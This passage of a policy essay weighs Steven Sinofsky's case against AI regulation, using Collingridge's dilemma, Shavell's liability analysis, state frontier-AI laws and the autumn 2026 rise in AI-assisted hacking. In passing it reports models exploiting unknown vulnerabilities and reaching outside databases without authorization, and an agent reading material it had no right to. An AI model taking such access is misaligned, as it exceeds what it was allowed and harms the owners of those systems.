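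Sinofsky's own account of the dot-com years is evidence against the view that AI is too immature for good rules. In his June 2025 interview, as TBPN Digest summarizes it, he said that every major prediction from 1993 onward, including grocery delivery and digital music, eventually came true, and that the entrepreneurs were wrong only about the timing. If people could foresee the main uses of the web that early, officials may be able to foresee some of the harms of AI.

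The 2023 executive order on AI listed, among other dangers, AI that could automatically find software vulnerabilities and use them in attacks. Sinofsky granted that such concerns were legitimate on their face, but he dismissed them because even poor models, and the internet without any models, already did these things. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, later recorded that models had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities and had gained unauthorized access to outside databases. The order was right about this danger, though it used a poor measure to identify the models that posed it.

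The precautionary principle holds that a possible serious harm justifies restrictions before the harm is proven. In a strict form, it requires inventors to prove that a product is safe. Sinofsky attacks this form when he calls the order's safety section "guilty until proven innocent". A milder form holds only that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. The milder form is enough to justify the reporting rule, and it is harder to object to. Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, starts from a premise much like Sinofsky's, that society will not fully understand AI's effects for decades, but he still wants governance now, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026).

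In his reply to Sinofsky, Betteridge argues that society already restricts other risky research. Nobody may run an experimental reactor in the middle of a city or do experimental chemistry in a garage. He says such rules "stifle innovation" and are entirely justified. Since the industry says AI will change the world, he thinks it should get used to "a little stifling too". Congress did set up licensing for private reactors in 1954, three years before the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear plant opened. But the bomb had already shown what nuclear fission could do, and AI had no equivalent in 2023. Betteridge offers only the industry's claims as evidence of what AI could do, and Thompson suspects that the leading companies raised the alarm because regulation would protect them from competitors.

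The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. American companies began selling leaded gasoline in 1923, for example, and the United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996, partly because refineries and engines had come to depend on it.

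Sinofsky relies on the early half of Collingridge's dilemma and says little about the late half. His best answer would be that software is easier to change than gasoline. Microsoft made Windows much safer after twenty years, and Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June 2026. He could add that laws become entrenched too, a risk that Singer and colleagues also see in acting too early. But this executive order lasted less than fifteen months, and in the same essay he complains that such orders are too easy to reverse. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can easily undo, and by that standard a temporary reporting rule was a fairly good one.

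The answer about software works for models that a company runs on its own servers, but not for open models, which anyone can download and keep. If an open model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies. Sinofsky strongly supports open models, so he needs an answer to the second half of Collingridge's dilemma more than most people do.

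## Whether existing law is enough

Waiting for AI to mature before regulating it carries little risk if existing law already deals with the harm it does in the meantime. In the 2023 essay in Hardcore Software, Sinofsky wrote that existing regulations cover every use of AI, and that the rise of computers had already shown this.

Sinofsky is talking about use-level rules, which apply to what someone does with a tool. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether the fraudster uses a letter, a phone or a chatbot. A model-level rule binds a model's developer because of what the model is or how the developer trained it. The reporting rule in the 2023 executive order was model-level, because anyone who trained a large enough model had to report it, regardless of what the model was used for.

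Rules on how people use AI do not require legislators to define it. The order's definition, taken from a 2020 law, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Sinofsky noted that this definition also fits a 1981 spreadsheet that fetched stock quotes by modem and advised its owner to buy or sell.

Rules about use can apply before anyone gets hurt, as the requirement for a driver's license does. Sinofsky tends to write as if they applied only afterward, but his own examples come from fields with many rules that apply beforehand.

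### Doctors, employers and self-driving cars

A doctor who makes a bad diagnosis can't escape a lawsuit by saying "the computer did it", and Sinofsky says the same goes for architects and inspectors. He is right, and the threat of a lawsuit gives professionals a good reason to check a model's output. But doctors also need a license before they see a patient, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews many diagnostic programs before companies may sell them. By 2025 it had authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI.

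Malpractice law also depends on there being a doctor. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump has nobody to sue except the developer. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had talked to the company's chatbot before he killed himself. The judge applied existing law to a new product, as Sinofsky would expect. But the claims were against the company that made the tool, and Sinofsky usually puts the responsibility on the person using it.

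His second example is discrimination, which he says is already illegal, and he calls the use of AI "completely ancillary" to it. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 after federal officials, relying on a 1967 law, accused it of using software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. However, the case came to light because one woman applied twice, with different birth dates, and got an interview only when she claimed to be younger. Few rejected applicants would think of doing that, and a subtler bias would have been much harder to catch.

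Sinofsky adds that the real reason people fear tools may be that they will expose bad decisions humans have been making all along. He cites redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in Black neighborhoods. Software can make bias easier to measure, provided someone outside the company can examine its decisions.

His third example is the self-driving car. He wrote that there was "absolutely no doubt" that such cars were safer than human drivers, and no doubt that the owner was responsible "no matter what". Waymo's later crash data suggest that he was right about the safety of its cars. But on October 2, 2023, a month before he wrote, a car run by its rival Cruise had dragged a pedestrian about twenty feet along a San Francisco street. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits, saying its cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. The state could do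 this because companies needed a permit to put driverless cars on the road. Ordinary cars must also meet federal safety standards before sale, although American manufacturers certify this themselves. In Europe, officials approve each model.

The owner does not always bear the blame, either. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver had been using Autopilot. The next month, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not ticket anyone, because the law assumed that a car had a driver. This was a small gap in how existing law covered AI, and a new law closed it in July 2026 by letting officers send a notice to the company.

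Existing law did not cover an early case of computer hacking. In the mid-1980s two British men broke into Prestel, an early online service, and into Prince Philip's mailbox on it. Prosecutors charged them under a forgery law because they had no law that fit better, and in 1988 the House of Lords ruled that it did not apply. Parliament made hacking a crime in 1990. Sinofsky himself wanted at least one new law, writing in his 2023 essay that "more substantial laws around data privacy are most needed".

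The summary of his July 2026 interview makes a weaker claim, that existing laws "may already address many" of the risks. This is much easier to defend, but the wording is a16z's, so it doesn't prove that Sinofsky has softened his position.

### Casado's more careful version

In a16z's podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Martin Casado, who leads the firm's infrastructure investments, and two of its policy staff make a similar case. They argue that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development until they better understand its marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to what people could already do without it. They say that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and soon out of date. They also say that uncertainty about such rules already discourages companies from releasing open models and drives researchers toward Chinese ones.

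The firm's policy also calls for giving enforcement agencies enough resources, and it accepts new laws where the evidence shows that existing ones fall short. This is better than Sinofsky's version, because it survives the discovery of a gap. (Casado and Sinofsky work for the same investor, so their agreement isn't independent support.)

Marginal risk is a sensible test, and Sinofsky applied a rough form of it when he said that the internet already did the dangerous things on the order's list. But somebody has to measure that risk, and the developer of a new model knows far more about what the model can do than anyone outside the company. A government that waits for evidence of marginal risk without requiring developers to provide it depends on what they choose to publish.

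In *AI regulation*, Mark Neely (2026), a business adviser in Sydney, summarizes Sinofsky's September 2026 post on government control and concludes that the harms seen so far "sit inside law we already have". His examples are an agent that read material it had no right to read and a vendor that kept quiet about it. The agent's access probably does fall under existing law, but the vendor's silence was illegal only if some law or contract required it to disclose what had happened.

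### Who benefits from rules

Sinofsky also objects to new rules because of the risk of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules meant to govern them to their own advantage. As an example, he imagines makers of gasoline cars writing the legal definition of a car before the first electric one reached the road. He counts 29 senior officials with a role under the order and argues that only the largest companies could deal with so many departments. He says new software companies already struggle with the security and privacy standards that customers and agencies demand.

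There is good evidence that compliance costs can work this way. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15% for European visitors soon after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. They also found that the market became more concentrated, with Google gaining relative to its smaller rivals.

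The order was a different kind of rule, however. Most of the 29 officials sat on a White House council that coordinated the agencies' own work, and a company did not need permission from each of them. For most models the reporting duty began above 10²⁶ operations, and a rough calculation shows how few companies that affected. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice:

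10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour, a low price for the time, that comes to about $140 million for a single training run. A start-up that could spend this much could also afford to write a report. Sinofsky's complaint is stronger for models trained mainly on biological data, whose threshold was a thousand times lower. At the same price, a run of that size cost about $140,000, which a small company could afford.

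Sinofsky wrote that he had "no idea" where the threshold numbers came from. His "good guess", for which he offered no evidence, was that the people testifying before Congress had picked limits that would not affect their own plans. At least one leading company was asking for regulation, as OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the Senate in May 2023 that powerful models should need a license. But the general threshold of 10²⁶ was above the estimated training compute of every model then on sale, and the leading companies were the most likely to cross it next. A company trying to burden its smaller competitors would have asked for a much lower number.

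Venture investors have interests of their own. *The Little Tech Agenda*, by the firm's founders (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), called bad government policies the biggest threat to start-ups. The firm later helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposed the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another major backer of the group, while Anthropic endorsed California's safety law. Large AI companies and their leaders are therefore divided over such laws, which is hard to reconcile with a simple account of regulatory capture.

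### What the state laws require

Three states have since passed model-level rules that seem designed with the complaint about small companies in mind. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. Smaller developers of these models only have to publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

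New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. The RAISE Act requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

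None of these laws requires developers to get state approval before releasing a model. In 2024, California considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after a16z and others campaigned against it.

Sinofsky says that officials know too little about AI to write good rules, but the surviving laws mostly help them learn more. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents that developers report. If the summaries show almost no serious incidents, they will be better evidence for his position than any story about the PC. SB 53 does have the weakness of any fixed compute threshold. Companies operating nationwide also have to meet three sets of requirements, which adds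 costs, though modest ones for a business with half a billion dollars in revenue.

### When liability works badly

Lawyers and economists had worked out a general answer to Sinofsky's question long before generative AI. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should regulate in advance. Liability works by making people pay for the harm they cause, so that they take care to avoid it. Shavell identified three conditions under which it works worse than regulation:

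- The harm is larger than the injurer can pay.
- The injurer may escape suit, for example because nobody can trace the harm.
- Regulators know more about the danger than the people creating it.

The first two weaken the incentive to be careful in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose an accident would cause harm *h* with probability *p*. A precaution that lowers *p* by Δ*p* is worth Δ*p* × *h* to society. To an injurer with assets *w* and a chance *q* of losing in court, it is worth only

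Δ*p* × *q* × min(*h*, *w*)

because the injurer can't lose more than it owns. Take a company with $50 million in assets whose product might cause $1 billion of harm, and suppose that victims would win in court 20% of the time. Reducing the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $10 million to society. The company saves 0.01 × 0.2 × $50 million, or $100,000. Left to liability alone, it will turn down any version of this precaution that costs more than a hundredth of what it is worth.

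Shavell also considered administrative costs, which favor Sinofsky's position. Courts act only when somebody is harmed, while a regulator has to supervise every company, including the careful ones. His third condition usually favors liability too, because companies tend to know their own products better than officials do. He concluded that liability and regulation work best together, and the law uses both for doctors and cars.

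Lawsuits can also discourage useful products. Jeffrey Snover, a former Microsoft engineer and a fellow at Harvard, expects AI to cause some harm however carefully companies build it, as vaccines do. Snover (2026) writes in *Steelmanning AI Policy with the AI Rosetta Stone* that a court is good at measuring one person's loss but "a terrible instrument" for weighing it against the benefits to everybody else. In the 1980s lawsuits drove several vaccine makers out of the American market, until Congress passed a law in 1986 that paid injured children from a common fund. A new law can therefore be easier on innovators than existing law. Sinofsky partly recognizes the danger of lawsuits, since he worries that singling out AI would help lawyers find people to sue and let insurers raise their rates.

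### AI-aided hacking in autumn 2026

Hacking is a hard test for Sinofsky's fourth step because it is already illegal. In the subtitle of his August 2026 essay *Armageddon by Anthropomorphism*, he grants that AI affects speed and scale in computer security but denies that the problem is fundamentally new.

Security experts largely agree with this. Marcus Hutchins (MalwareTech), who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, published *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) four days later. He points out that attackers have automated their work since at least 1988, when a Cornell student released the Morris worm, and says that effective defenses do not need AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used wording close to Sinofsky's in its annual review. Its *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but will probably increase their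 speed, scale and efficiency.

On November 24 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined security-testing software, in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. But it said an agent could find a forgotten key in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

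Sinofsky is therefore right about the nature of the problem, but a large enough change in scale can still make a law ineffective. Two of Shavell's conditions apply. Most hackers could never pay for the damage they do, and many escape the courts because they are anonymous, abroad or working for a government. The United States charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in 2018, but he has never stood trial. The police fall further behind when one such person can run many attacks at once.

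The third condition is less clear. AI companies know their models best, but an intelligence agency sees attacks across a whole country, although it too sees them late. On November 3 British officials were warning of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but experts had not yet seen an increase in exploitation to match the number of newly found flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC dated the rise in attacks to September. Sinofsky wants officials to wait until somebody demonstrates harm, which in this case took about two months.

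In October, attackers exploited newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime critic of the AI companies, thinks nobody needed to wait for these attacks. In *On technological fatalism and the imminent cybersecurity disaster*, Häggström (2026) argues that events had pointed to them all year, beginning in January, when Altman warned that OpenAI's models were becoming dangerously good at hacking.

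Even so, the state laws might not have stopped the attacks. The NCSC blamed open models and stolen access, and many open models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations or come from companies that an American state can't easily reach. If good security practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks, a better rule would require organizations to follow it, as European Union law already does for hospitals and power companies. Such a rule would apply before any harm occurred, but it wouldn't be specific to AI, so Sinofsky could support it while still objecting to rules for models.

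Frontier models are harder to handle this way. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public and gave selected software makers early access so they could fix their products first. Burke (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* that Mythos found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" flaws that month in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing program. Microsoft could not fix them as fast as the model found them. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported another "significant step up" on December 1, after two models solved the hardest hacking test that the country's AI Security Institute had built.

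Anthropic gave Microsoft that head start voluntarily. A developer that released a similar model to everyone on the first day would probably not have broken any hacking law, because it would not have hacked anyone itself. It would have violated SB 53 only if its own published framework had promised more caution.
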